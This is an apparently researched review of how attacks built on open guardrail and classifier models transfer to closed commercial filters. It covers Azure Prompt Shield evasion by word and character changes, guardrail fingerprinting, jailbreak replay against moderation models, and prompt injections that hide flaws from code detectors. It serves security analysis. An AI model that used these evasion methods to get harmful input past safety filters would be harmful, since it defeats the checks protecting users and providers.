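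Agreement on a different collection of prompts was a better guide to the transfer rate. Copies of the first Gemma model reached an F1 score of 0.9 with 20% of the layers when the training and test prompts came from the same collection. When the test prompts came from the other collection, the copies needed 50% of the layers to reach that score, which is about where the transfer rate levelled off. A researcher who copies a commercial filter should therefore test the copy on a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on.

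For most models, the transfer rate was also higher on the collection where the original made more mistakes. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that those copies had more of the original's errors to learn from.

In the other direction, from the copy to the full model, transfer rates for three of the five models peaked above 70%, when the copy had about 60% of the layers. Attacks developed on a copy with half of Llama 2's layers succeeded against the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks developed on the full model. Llama 2 had failed to refuse only 2 of the 520 unaltered harmful prompts in that collection, so prompts it failed to refuse without an attack can't explain the 70%.

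The copy may have been a better source of attacks than the model it came from because the two attacks had different goals. The direct attack tried to make Llama 2 begin its answer with particular words, while the attack on the copy only had to change a verdict, which the team considers easier. An attack counted as successful if the model didn't refuse, even if its answer was neither harmful nor useful.

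An outsider could not repeat this on a closed filter, because the copies contained the originals' weights. The closest an outsider could come is with a filter whose provider lightly retrained an open model. The outsider could download most of that filter's layers, and the copy would have to learn only the rest from the filter's verdicts. If the base model were private, the copy would have to learn everything from verdicts, but the experiments with copies that lacked the original's weights give no transfer rate for a filter.

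### Identifying the guardrail

An attacker may not need a copy if the closed filter is an open guardrail running behind a product. The attacker only has to work out which one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, developed a test for this that uses false alarms. Using white-box access to a candidate guardrail, they prepared 50 prompts that the candidate wrongly flags and that other guardrails should pass. If a product refuses them, it probably runs the candidate or something made from it. The result is a match score:

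match score = (min(r, c) / c)²

Here c is the share of the prompts the candidate flags when tested directly, and r is the share the product refuses. A score above 0.5 counts as a match, which means the product refuses at least 71% as many prompts as the candidate flags.

The candidates were WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. For each of two chat models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the team assembled 11 test products, ten with different guardrails and one with none. The test classified every product correctly, whether the guardrail read the requests or the answers. It also correctly classified all 36 products that combined various guardrails on requests and answers. The team built all these products from known parts, so the results may not hold for commercial products with additional rules and filters.

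Retraining did not hide a guardrail's origin. The two Aegis models are versions of the original Llama Guard that their developers retrained on other data, and their match scores on prompts prepared for Llama Guard were 1.00 and 0.81. The model that scored 0.81 refused about 90% as many of the prompts as Llama Guard did. Llama Guard 3 scored up to 0.44 on prompts prepared for Llama Guard 2, which means it refused about two thirds as many as Llama Guard 2 did. In the test on requests, no other guardrail scored above 0.05 on the prompts prepared for WildGuard.

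These errors are harmless prompts being flagged, whereas evasion means harmful prompts getting through. But they fit the theory's prediction that errors transfer best between closely related models, and they suggest that a company can't protect a downloaded guardrail from transfer just by retraining it on some of its own data.

Unrelated guardrails made different errors partly because the team had searched for prompts that set off only one of them. When the team left out the ordinary questions normally included in each prompt, products with the other three guardrails refused 78% to 98% of the prompts prepared for Llama Guard 3. Some of those prompts may have looked harmful to any reader, so these figures don't reliably measure transfer, but they do show that low overlap can result from the search.

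Identification would change the odds because the attacker could then work on the target's own weights. Suppose a product runs one of five open guardrails, all equally likely, and an attack works 80% of the time if the attacker practised on the right one, as white-box attacks on Llama Guard 2 did, and 5% otherwise. An attacker who picks a guardrail at random can expect a success rate of

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

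An attacker who identifies the guardrail first can expect 80% of attacks to succeed. Testing for each candidate guardrail takes about 50 harmless requests, which a provider watching for misuse might not recognise as preparation for an attack. A developer can also use the test legitimately, to check whether someone is running its guardrail without permission.

The gain depends on the filter being related to a public model. Yang, Wu and colleagues argue that many products use such filters, because retraining an existing guardrail is easier than building one, and they cite more than a million downloads of one Aegis model. They describe identifying a fully proprietary guardrail as a harder, separate problem and leave it for later work. The test would find no match for such a guardrail.

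## Tests on commercial text filters

Researchers have got many inputs past commercial text filters, but rarely with attacks developed on an open guardrail. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with its test of Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Most other tests either reuse prompts that worked against a chat model or query the filter directly.

### Azure Prompt Shield with and without an open model

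The open model in this test was Protect AI v2, a prompt injection detector with 184 million parameters. The attacker used it only to rank the words in each prompt by their influence on the detector's verdict. Without the detector, the attacker had to rank the words using Azure's labels. Azure's verdicts helped steer the attack with either ranking, so this was transfer-assisted search.

Hackett and colleagues found the first weaknesses in Azure in February 2024, and Microsoft closed the case that June. The paper doesn't give a date for the guided attacks, but they came after Protect AI released v2 on 21 April 2024. Microsoft may have changed the filter since.

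Mindgard, which presents the paper as its own research in *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, sells automated attack testing for AI systems and benefits if customers doubt their filters. In its summary, Mindgard states that using open models made attacks on closed targets more successful, but it doesn't give the size of the increase. It also writes "models" and "targets" in the plural, although the test used one of each. Mindgard reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledged the problems.

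The table groups the eight attack methods by the kind of change they make. "Unguided" means the attacker used only Azure's answers, and "guided" means the word ranking came from Protect AI v2.

| Kind of change | Injections past Azure, unguided | Injections past Azure, guided | Jailbreaks past Azure, unguided (of 78) | Jailbreaks past Azure, guided (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement, first method | 63.0% | 71.0% | 9 | 10 |
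| Word replacement, second method | 65.3% | 73.1% | 9 | 11 |
| Word replacement, third method | 62.0% | 72.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Word replacement, fourth method | 61.3% | 71.6% | 12 | 15 |
| Word replacement, fifth method | 63.0% | 72.1% | 9 | 10 |
| Spelling changes, first method | 63.7% | 67.4% | 12 | 14 |
| Spelling changes, second method | 62.2% | 61.6% | 11 | 9 |
| Words and spelling | 70.0% | 70.8% | 9 | 12 |

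The paper gives only percentages. The jailbreak counts are reconstructed from them, which is possible because every percentage matches a whole number of prompts out of 78. The other recalculations below are not in the paper either.

On the 476 prompt injections, guidance from the open model raised the average success rate from 63.8% to 70.0%, or 234 more evasions in 3,808 attempts. (The paper's text gives the unguided average as 62.91%, slightly below the mean of the eight figures in its table.) Nearly all of the gain came from the five methods that only replace words. Each got 37 to 49 more injections through, which is unlikely to be chance. The three methods that change spelling got 19 more through in total. Hackett and colleagues write that they don't know why the ranking carried over from one detector to the other.

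### Natural misses in the Azure results

A 70% success rate overstates the attacks' effect, because Azure flagged only 58.92% of the injections before they were altered. That percentage is consistent with Azure missing 267 of 650 prompts, the number in the collection before Hackett and colleagues removed 174 that they classed as jailbreaks. If Azure missed the same share of the remaining 476, about 196 of them would have got through without any attack.

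The paper doesn't make clear whether these natural misses count as successes. Its definition of success, an altered prompt that the guardrail classifies as benign, would include them, and some of its figures appear to include them too. NVIDIA's open detector missed 10 of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks, and three kinds of character change each got exactly 10 past it. An older Protect AI detector missed one unaltered jailbreak, and three kinds of change each got exactly one past it. If the team had excluded natural misses, a change with no effect would have scored zero.

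Those figures come from separate tests of character changes, but the word-change results support the same conclusion. The best guided attack got 348 of the 476 injections past Azure. If natural misses counted as failed attacks, at most 128 of the 476 injections could be natural misses, and at least 139 of the 174 prompts that the team removed would also have to be natural misses. Azure would then have missed 80% of the removed jailbreaks, which seems unlikely because it caught 90% of the jailbreaks in the other collection.

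If natural misses count as successes and remained misses after the attacks, the average success rate among the injections that Azure normally flags would be about 39% without the open model and 49% with it. This correction would lower the attacks' success rates but raise the open model's contribution from six percentage points to about ten. The contribution could be from eight to 14 points, depending on how many of the natural misses were among the 476.

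### The jailbreak recount

On jailbreaks, the study provides hardly any evidence that the open model helped. Across all eight methods, the number of prompts that got through rose from 81 to 91 out of 624 attempts. Six methods improved, one stayed the same and one got two fewer prompts through. The paper reports each gain as a relative change, and the largest, 33.33%, was an increase from 9 prompts to 12; no method gained more than three prompts.

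Three extra prompts could easily be luck. Even if no other prompts changed outcome, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The eight methods also aren't eight independent tests, because they all used the same 78 prompts.

Azure missed 8 of the 78 jailbreaks before any changes. Mindgard found a similar rate in a separate test, where Azure caught 89.03% of unaltered jailbreaks. If the 8 count as successes, the unguided attacks changed Azure's verdict on between one and four of the other 70 jailbreaks, and the guided attacks on between one and seven. The average success rates on those 70 would then be 3.0% for unguided attacks and 4.8% for guided ones. If the 8 count as failures, the averages on the 70 are 14.5% and 16.3%. The choice greatly affects how robust Azure looks, but in both cases guidance from the open model added ten evasions across the eight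 methods.

Protect AI v2 was also a strange choice for ranking the words in jailbreaks. Its maker specifies that it isn't for detecting jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues left it out of their tests of jailbreak resistance for that reason, but still used its word rankings on jailbreaks. A detector trained to recognise jailbreaks, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, might have ranked the words better. Jailbreaks also tend to be longer than injections, so changing a few words may affect the classification less, whichever model picks them.

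### What the comparison leaves out

The unguided attacks are a useful baseline that most transfer studies lack. But they show only that a ranking from Protect AI v2 was better than one from Azure's labels, which contain very little information. A random ranking would have shown whether the labels were any use. A ranking from an ordinary language model, or from a person asked to underline the suspicious words, would have shown whether the attacker needed a guardrail model. If a person's ranking worked as well, withholding the weights of Protect AI v2 would not have prevented the attacks.

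Success rates also don't measure how many queries an attack needs, and reducing that number may be the main benefit of the open model. An attacker who uses Azure to work out which words matter needs many queries, perhaps one for every word in the prompt. With an open model, the attacker can do this step in private. The guided attack might therefore have used far fewer queries even where it succeeded no more often, as Suya and colleagues found with image classifiers. Hackett and colleagues compared success rates, not query counts.

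Some of the altered prompts that evaded the filter may no longer have been harmful. The paper includes two examples of injections that got past Azure only with guidance from the open model. In one, the replacement word reverses the first instruction, so the prompt tells the model to respect its safety rules. The team checked whether altered prompts still worked, but acknowledges that this needs more rigorous testing.

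Azure was easier to evade than two open detectors, even though its weights are secret. Without guidance, the eight methods got over 60% of injections past Azure on average. With full access to the detector, the same methods averaged only 2.76% against Prompt Guard and 14.76% against a detector from the security company Vijil. Much of the difference comes from injections that Azure missed even when they were unaltered. Of the 650 unaltered injections, Prompt Guard missed one and Vijil's detector missed six. The two open detectors may also flag a lot of harmless text. This is unknown because the study tested the detectors only on attacks.

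### Character changes that need no open model

Hackett and colleagues also tried twelve fixed ways of altering individual characters in the same prompts without changing the words. These changes need no source model and no feedback from the target. On average, they got 72.0% of injections and 60.2% of jailbreaks past Azure, compared with 70.0% and 14.6% for the guided word changes.

For jailbreaks, the simple character changes worked about four times as often as the attacks that used an open model. For injections, the two methods worked about equally well, but the character changes took only one submission per prompt. All of these figures probably include prompts that the filters would have missed even without an attack. An attacker who knew about the character changes would have had little reason to download Protect AI v2.

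The averages combine very different results. Six of the twelve kinds of change got all 78 jailbreaks past Azure, while most of the others got fewer than one in five past it. An attacker might therefore also use an open guardrail to test all the changes first, then submit only those that get past it. The paper doesn't test this approach, but its figures make a test possible for eleven of the twelve changes, because the open detectors received the same altered prompts as Azure.

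| Open detector | Prompts | Changes that got every prompt past it | Average success of those changes on Azure | Average success of the rest on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Jailbreaks | 7 of 11 | 61% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard | Injections | 7 of 11 | 76% | 70% |
| Protect AI v1 | Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 | 70% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | Injections | 3 of 11 | 56% | 81% |
| Protect AI v2 | Injections | 2 of 11 | 75% | 74% |
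| NVIDIA's detector | Jailbreaks | 8 of 11 | 67% | 59% |
| Vijil's detector | Injections | 6 of 11 | 77% | 71% |

Testing attacks on an open detector first would hardly have helped against Azure. The changes that completely defeated the open detector did slightly better on Azure than the other changes in five of the seven comparisons, and worse in two. Eleven changes are too few to detect a small advantage, but a large one would probably have shown up in at least some of the comparisons.

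Success against Prompt Guard did not reliably predict success against Azure. Seven kinds of change got every jailbreak past Prompt Guard. Four of them also got every jailbreak past Azure, but the other three each got only between 6 and 10 of the 78 through, about as many as Azure missed with no changes.

An attacker who chose methods by testing them on Protect AI v2 would have discarded most of the ones that worked on Azure. Only two kinds of change got every injection past Protect AI v2, and none of the other nine got more than about 17% past it. On Azure, those nine got an average of 74% of injections through, and two of them got every injection through.

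Nobody developed these changes on an open detector, so the figures measure shared weaknesses, and attacks that adapt to a source model might behave differently. The figures are consistent with the idea that preprocessing errors transfer only between systems that clean text in the same way. Mindgard attributes the success of the most effective changes to tokenizers that discard part of the text before the classifier processes it, a weakness largely unrelated to what the classifier has learned about harm.

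### Prompts developed on chat models

In a replay study, researchers develop jailbreaks on an open chat model and then submit them, unchanged, to a filter. These studies often report high success rates against commercial filters. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) developed prompts from 520 harmful requests on four open chat models to which they had full access. The models generated several answers to each prompt and picked the best one. The researchers then gave the prompts to Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two of OpenAI's moderation models. Prompts from the most effective source, Llama 3.1 8B, got past the four classifiers about 82% of the time on average.

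The 82% averages results on two open guardrails and two closed ones, so it is not a rate for closed filters alone. It also comes from the best of the four source models. OpenAI's older moderation model, which handles only text, let through the most attacks.

Nahin and colleagues don't report how often the filters passed the unaltered requests, and OpenAI's older model may have passed many of them. The 520 requests include fraud, misinformation and cybersecurity, which were not among the categories in OpenAI's 2023 work on moderation. A filter with no category for fraud will pass a plain request for help with a scam, so if it also passes the jailbroken version, that doesn't show the jailbreak had any effect.

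Prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B did best against the guardrails, and also against closed chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even though Llama was the hardest of the four source models to attack. In the main test, the method succeeded on it 46.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for Qwen3 8B. Nahin and colleagues suggest that the attack has to find more sophisticated prompts to succeed against a resistant model. If so, a more robust open model may be more useful for developing attacks, even if it isn't a guardrail.

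An older replay study shows that a filter's pass rate may have little to do with the quality of an attack. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, to develop text to add to harmful requests. They submitted the combined prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Azure, which had separate content filters for requests and answers. These filters were a different product from Prompt Shield. The reported percentages are consistent with 180 attempts for each kind of added text.

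| Share of attempts that got past | Unreadable text | Unreadable text, with a penalty for oddness | Readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter | 90.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| The input filter and GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| Both filters and GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| The input filter and GPT-4 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| Both filters and GPT-4 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 28.9% |

The unreadable text got past the input filter most often, 90.0% of the time, but never worked on GPT-4. The readable text was by far the best jailbreak, although the filter stopped it about twice as often. The pass rate alone is therefore a misleading measure of an attack's success. Zhu and colleagues also give no pass rate for the requests without added text. The filter may well have passed most of them, in which case adding readable text could even have caused it to block some it would otherwise have passed.

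The chat model stopped much more than the filters did, at least when the added text was unreadable. The output filter blocked under a quarter of the answers that reached it from GPT-3.5, and almost none from GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues judged whether the chat model had complied by checking its answers for standard refusal phrases. Compared with human labels, this method overstated success by 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4.

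A more recent study, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), replayed attacks developed on one open chat model against OpenAI's and Google's models and scored only the final answers. It reports that the attacks drew harmful content 76.7% of the time, and content with the highest harm score 22.5% of the time. Any filter in front of those models must have let the successful prompts through, but if no filter was running, the result is not evidence about filters.

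### Why replay is weaker evidence

Replay studies can show that a commercial filter misses many jailbreaks, but they provide much weaker evidence about transfer from an open guardrail, because the prompts were developed without one. The attack was designed to find text that would make a chat model answer, and getting past a filter was a side effect. Without a source classifier, it is also impossible to calculate a transfer rate.

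Keeping guardrail weights private would not have prevented these attacks either, because they needed only an open chat model. Their success mostly raises the baseline for measuring how much an open guardrail helps attackers. If replayed prompts already get past a filter 80% of the time, practising on a guardrail can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points.

Replaying prompts could still show whether open and closed classifiers make the same mistakes if both receive the same prompts, as in the test by Nahin and colleagues. If OpenAI's filter cleared 90% of the prompts that Llama Guard clears and 40% of those it flags, a pass from Llama Guard would help an attacker predict which prompts OpenAI's filter would clear. If OpenAI's filter cleared 82% of both groups, checking prompts on Llama Guard first wouldn't help. An average over four classifiers can't distinguish between these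 cases.

### Other vendors and the frontier labs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against Google's Model Armor, another proprietary filter, and against two open detectors, Prompt Guard and one from Protect AI. Its automated attack used each detector's verdict and confidence score to adjust its prompts. Competition participants also found hundreds of successful attacks and did at least as well as the automated method.

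The attack used feedback from the target itself, so the results aren't evidence of transfer. Where an attack already evades a filter more than nine times out of ten, developing it on an open guardrail first could barely raise the success rate. Doing so could still reduce the number of queries to the target, especially if the service hid its confidence scores.

The filters that matter most in late 2026 are the misuse classifiers on frontier models, and the public evidence about them comes from attacks other than transfer. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that bypassed Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 using only their flagged-or-not verdicts. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports another successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which required permission to retrain the chat model behind them.

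As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that isolates how much an open guardrail model would help an attacker get past a frontier lab's classifiers, so the transfer rate could be close to zero or quite high. The nearest evidence is that attacks prepared on a proxy pipeline succeeded 33% of the time against filters built from an open model.

The query-only result shows that such classifiers can fail even when the attacker has no open model. An open guardrail might reduce the number of flagged requests an attacker sends before one gets through. If it saved as many queries as source models did in attacks on image classifiers, it would probably help an attacker more than the six to ten percentage points that Protect AI v2 added against Azure.

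Anthropic or OpenAI could measure transfer more easily than outsiders, who might lose their accounts before collecting enough results to calculate a rate. The companies' staff could develop altered inputs on several open guardrails, submit them to their own classifier with the usual controls, and read the scores that customers never see.

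## Tests on commercial image, email and code classifiers

Attacks developed on open models have bypassed commercial image and code classifiers. In tests where the attacker got no feedback from the target, average success rates for a single attempt ranged from about 3% to 76%. Some studies also tried random changes, which occasionally worked as well as changes developed on a source model.

### Copies of hosted classifiers

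In an early extraction attack on commercial services, Papernot, Jha and colleagues copied image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2016). They trained each copy using only the labels the service returned.

The targets were classifiers that recognised handwritten digits. The researchers created them by uploading a standard set of digits to each company's platform, which trained a classifier automatically and kept its weights hidden. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's platform was meant for customers to use with their own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision service came ready-made and trained on Google's own images. The results therefore apply to automatically trained digit classifiers, not to the products these companies sold for recognising photographs.

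With 800 queries per copy, the attack made Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% after several thousand queries. These are shares of all 10,000 altered digits, including any that failed to fool the copy and any that the target would have misread anyway. Excluding the digits the target would have misread anyway makes little difference. Amazon's classifier misread about 8% of the unaltered digits, and even if it misread all of those again once they were altered, the attack worked on 95.9% of the rest.

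Attacks transferred even from inaccurate copies. The MetaMind copy recognised only 81% of digits correctly. Another copy, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, recognised only 67%, yet 78.72% of the attacks developed on it worked on MetaMind's classifier.

The 96% result against Amazon is probably close to a best case for the attacker. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier used logistic regression, a simple linear method, and so did the copy. The attack could also change every pixel by up to 30% of the range between black and white.

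Papernot and colleagues separately tested a defence against transfer on a digit classifier they had trained themselves. When they trained it on digits altered as much as the attacker's, only 1.31% of transferred attacks worked. When the alterations were half as large, 38.54% worked.

### Attacks prepared without the target

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested pure transfer to Clarifai, a commercial photo-labelling service. The researchers knew nothing about its models or training data. They first submitted 100 unaltered photographs and judged that Clarifai labelled all of them correctly, so they didn't have to exclude any that were mislabelled before the attack.

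The researchers then submitted versions of the photographs that they had altered to make open image models give a particular wrong label. When they used one open model to make the alterations, 57 of 100 photographs received labels unrelated to their content, but only 2 received a label close to the intended one. When they used four open models together, those numbers rose to 76 and 18 (the 95% interval for the 18 is about 12% to 27%). Using several models clearly helped, although the researchers judged the labels themselves because Clarifai's labels didn't match those of the open models.

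Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test on image services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They combined different source models, training methods and attack methods in 180 ways, and applied each combination to 200 photographs per task. The two tasks were recognising objects and classifying people as male or female, though Google's service didn't offer the second.

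| Service | Objects, attacks using the source's gradients | Objects, random noise | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Except for the random noise result, the figures are averages over many combinations, all using source models of the same design, so they show what an attacker could expect from picking a combination at random. The figures also count photographs that a service would have misclassified without an attack. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services, partly because they had to choose a confidence threshold for each one and match its labels to their own by hand.

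The random noise did better than the average gradient-based attack on every service. Mao and colleagues drew noise at random until it fooled the source model or they had tried 1,000 times, so they used the source model only to check the noise. The noise changed every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so the total change was larger than in many of the other attacks. A well-chosen attack could also beat the noise. The study's regression implies a success rate of about 45% on Google for the best pairing of a source model with a gradient-based method.

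Mao and colleagues compared their results with six findings from earlier laboratory experiments. One held up on the commercial services, two held up partly and three didn't. The confirmed finding was that attacks taking a single step along the source model's gradient transfer better than attacks that refine the image repeatedly, probably because repeated refinement fits the image too closely to the source model. One finding that didn't hold up was that simpler source models work better. On the commercial services, a source model of medium depth could work better than both shallower and deeper ones.

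On the object task, the choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in success rates, the attack method for 24%, and the source model's training for only about 1%. An attacker facing a robust service therefore had little to gain from retraining the source model, at least within the one model family analyzed.

The male/female task has only two possible answers, so it resembles a guardrail more closely than object recognition does. Attacks on it had average success rates between 2.8% and 11.7%. The rates also depended on the direction of the error, with Baidu's service misclassifying altered photographs of men much more often than those of women.

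### Leaked scores from an email filter

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for an extraction attack on Proofpoint's email filter, a working security product. The code collects the filter's scores and trains a copy of its scoring model. An attacker could learn from the copy how to write emails that receive better scores, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NIST, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020).

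The filter recorded its spam scores in email headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if an email was addressed to someone who didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return it to the sender with the scores still attached. Customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in their other systems, and Proofpoint says that removing it doesn't make the filter less effective.

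The code shows how to copy the model, but there is weaker evidence that the copy helped malicious emails get through. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the researchers used what they had learned to get past the live system. Neither AVID nor NIST gives a number of emails or a success rate, so the transfer rate is unknown.

Proofpoint disputed how much the attack mattered in practice. It said the leaked score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine played no part in detecting viruses or malware. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. If these claims are accurate, a copy trained on old scores could plausibly become less accurate quickly.

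Proofpoint rated the leak's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It recommended that customers reject messages to nonexistent recipients before they reach the internal mail server, and offered header removal as an option. The company therefore treated the leak mainly as a configuration problem, although its response lists all versions of the product as affected.

### AI detectors of vulnerable code

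Some software companies use language models to check new code for security flaws before accepting it. These detectors resemble text guardrails more than image classifiers do, since they read text and return one of two verdicts. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested whether attacks developed on an open model could hide flaws from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5-mini (2025).

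Sun and colleagues used ten flawed functions and white-box access to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, to develop text for five kinds of edit that shouldn't change what a program does. They then applied the edits, without further adjustment, to 5,000 flawed functions. They developed the attack without feedback from OpenAI's models, so it relied entirely on transfer.

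GPT-4o had flagged 2,300 of the unaltered functions and GPT-5-mini 3,681. Sun and colleagues calculated success rates on those functions only, which excludes natural misses:

| Kind of edit | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 31.1% | 10.6% |
| Text that the compiler ignores, first kind | 65.5% | 18.3% |
| Text that the compiler ignores, second kind | 71.6% | 28.1% |
| Text that the compiler ignores, third kind | 42.4% | 21.6% |
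| Code that never runs | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| At least one of the five | 87.0% | 44.0% |

The 87.0% and 44.0% figures are the shares of functions for which at least one of five altered versions evaded detection. An attacker who submits only one version should expect a rate from the rows above, at most 71.6% for GPT-4o and 28.1% for GPT-5-mini. If the five edits had succeeded independently, the pooled rates would have been about 97% and 66%. The actual rates are lower because different edits tended to succeed on the same functions.

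GPT-5-mini's greater resistance may be partly due to a tendency to flag code whether or not it is harmful. It flagged 54.4% of 500 harmless functions, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues question whether a detector with such a high false-alarm rate is suitable for use on its own, even without an attacker. The Granite Guardian models had the same problem.

How much the source model contributed depends on the kind of edit. For one kind, text developed on the source model succeeded 91.5% of the time against an open detector, compared with 13.2% for random text of the same length. For renaming, the difference was probably much smaller. Random new names succeeded 7% to 30% of the time, depending on the detector, while names developed on the source model succeeded 31.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.6% on GPT-5-mini.

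An attacker might not have needed a source model, because a simple prompt injection planted in the code succeeded 55% to 99% of the time across the detectors. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness because it exploits the required answer format instead of the model's understanding of code, but an attacker could use either weakness to get flawed code accepted.

The study also tested whether larger source models produce better attacks. The target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the same family as the sources, and the only edit was renaming:

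| Source model | Flaws hidden, of 1,121 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 77 | 6.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 72 | 6.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 302 | 26.9% |
| The target itself, 32 billion parameters | 1,038 | 92.6% |

The largest separate source model did about four times as well as the two small ones, but all three were from the same model family as the target. Size helped much less against GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter source with the 32-billion-parameter one raised the success rate of renaming only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

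### Image moderation with no source model

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) measured how well an attacker could evade image-moderation services without a source model. The audit tested Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation on 1,000 pornographic images. It applied seven ordinary edits, such as colour changes, blurring and added noise, that anyone can make with free software.

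Each service first classified the unaltered images, and only those it flagged counted toward its success rates. The table gives the results for the three colour changes and for the noise that Alecci and colleagues highlight:

| Edit | Amazon (962 flagged) | Google (985 flagged) | OpenAI (912 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colour change | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Second colour change | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
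| Third colour change | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Noise, with a limit on distortion | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

These are single-attempt rates. Alecci and colleagues chose the strength of the noise by measuring how similar the altered image was to the original, without consulting the services' verdicts. In another test on OpenAI's service, they tried many strengths on each image and set no limit on distortion. Over 99% of the images got through at least once, but the noise may have largely destroyed some of them.

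The figures can't be used to rank the services fairly either, because only OpenAI's service returns a yes/no verdict. For Amazon, Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if the service attached any moderation label to it. For Google, they required a rating of at least "likely". Different rules would have changed both the number of flagged images and the success rates.

Success also depended on the kind of harmful content. The second colour change got 8.1% of the pornographic images past OpenAI's service, but 34.7% of the flagged images from a collection that also included violence and self-harm. It also got 21.5% of the flagged memes from a hate speech collection past the service. A transfer test that used only pornographic images could therefore set the baseline too low for other content.

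Alecci and colleagues didn't test attacks developed on open image guardrails, so their results don't show whether those attacks would do better. But such an attack would have to succeed more than about 30% of the time, with similar visible distortion, before any of its success could be attributed to the open model.

### How far the results apply to text guardrails

Revealing scores is a direct danger for text classifiers too. Proofpoint's scores leaked through a side channel, but some moderation services publish theirs. Alecci and colleagues report that OpenAI's omni-moderation accepts both text and images, returns a confidence score for each category and is free to use within limits, so someone building a copy wouldn't need a leak. The misuse classifiers on frontier models reveal much less, but a provider that leaves scores out of its main response still has to keep them out of logs and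 error messages that customers can see.

Papernot and colleagues needed only labels, but each label was a choice among ten digits, which can provide up to log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a guardrail's verdict. Images of digits are also harmless, so nobody had a reason to suspend the account. Copying a text filter from its verdicts would probably take far more than 800 queries.

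The evidence on whether a shared base model helps attacks transfer is mixed. Sun and colleagues' edits, all developed on a Qwen model, succeeded 27% to 99% of the time on the larger Qwen model, depending on the kind of edit. On Llama 3.1, which is from an unrelated family, they succeeded 35% to 99% of the time. On StarCoder2, another unrelated model, one kind of edit succeeded 87% of the time and the other four at most 4%. A shared base may help an attacker, as it did in the tests on chat models trained to resist prompt injection, but attacks can transfer without one. OpenAI describes omni-moderation as built on GPT-4o, whose weights are private, and the results on code suggest that a private base alone would not prevent transfer.

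The results that depend on pixels are the least relevant to text. Random noise worked well on the commercial image services because it could change every pixel slightly and leave the picture recognisable, whereas randomly changing every word of a message would destroy its meaning. The code edits are a better guide, but they may overstate the risk for chat systems. A compiler discards comments, so an attacker can put any text in them without affecting the program. In a chat system, strange text may get past the filter and then fail on the main model, as Zhu and colleagues' unreadable additions did on GPT-4.

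The oldest results also come from unusually favourable conditions for transfer. The digit classifiers and their copies used the same ten labels, and Amazon's classifier was linear. An open guardrail and a closed filter may have much less in common. The image services that Mao and colleagues tested had probably learned from large private collections, and average transfer rates to them were below 25%. The code detectors were general chat models following written instructions, and single edits got past them 11% to 72% of the time. Rates for a filter that is a prompted chat model should be closer to those for code. The image services may be the better comparison for a filter trained on private attack data, although half of the laboratory findings that Mao and colleagues checked did not hold even between image classifiers.

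## What the evidence means for running closed filters and publishing open ones

A company that runs a closed filter can try to make its errors differ from those of public models, or make them harder to find from outside. Only different errors reduce pure transfer, because the attacker develops the attack without learning anything from the filter. No published test appears to have measured transfer to a commercial text filter before and after such a change. The evidence comes from chat models, open guardrails and pipelines that researchers built.

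### Making the filter's errors different

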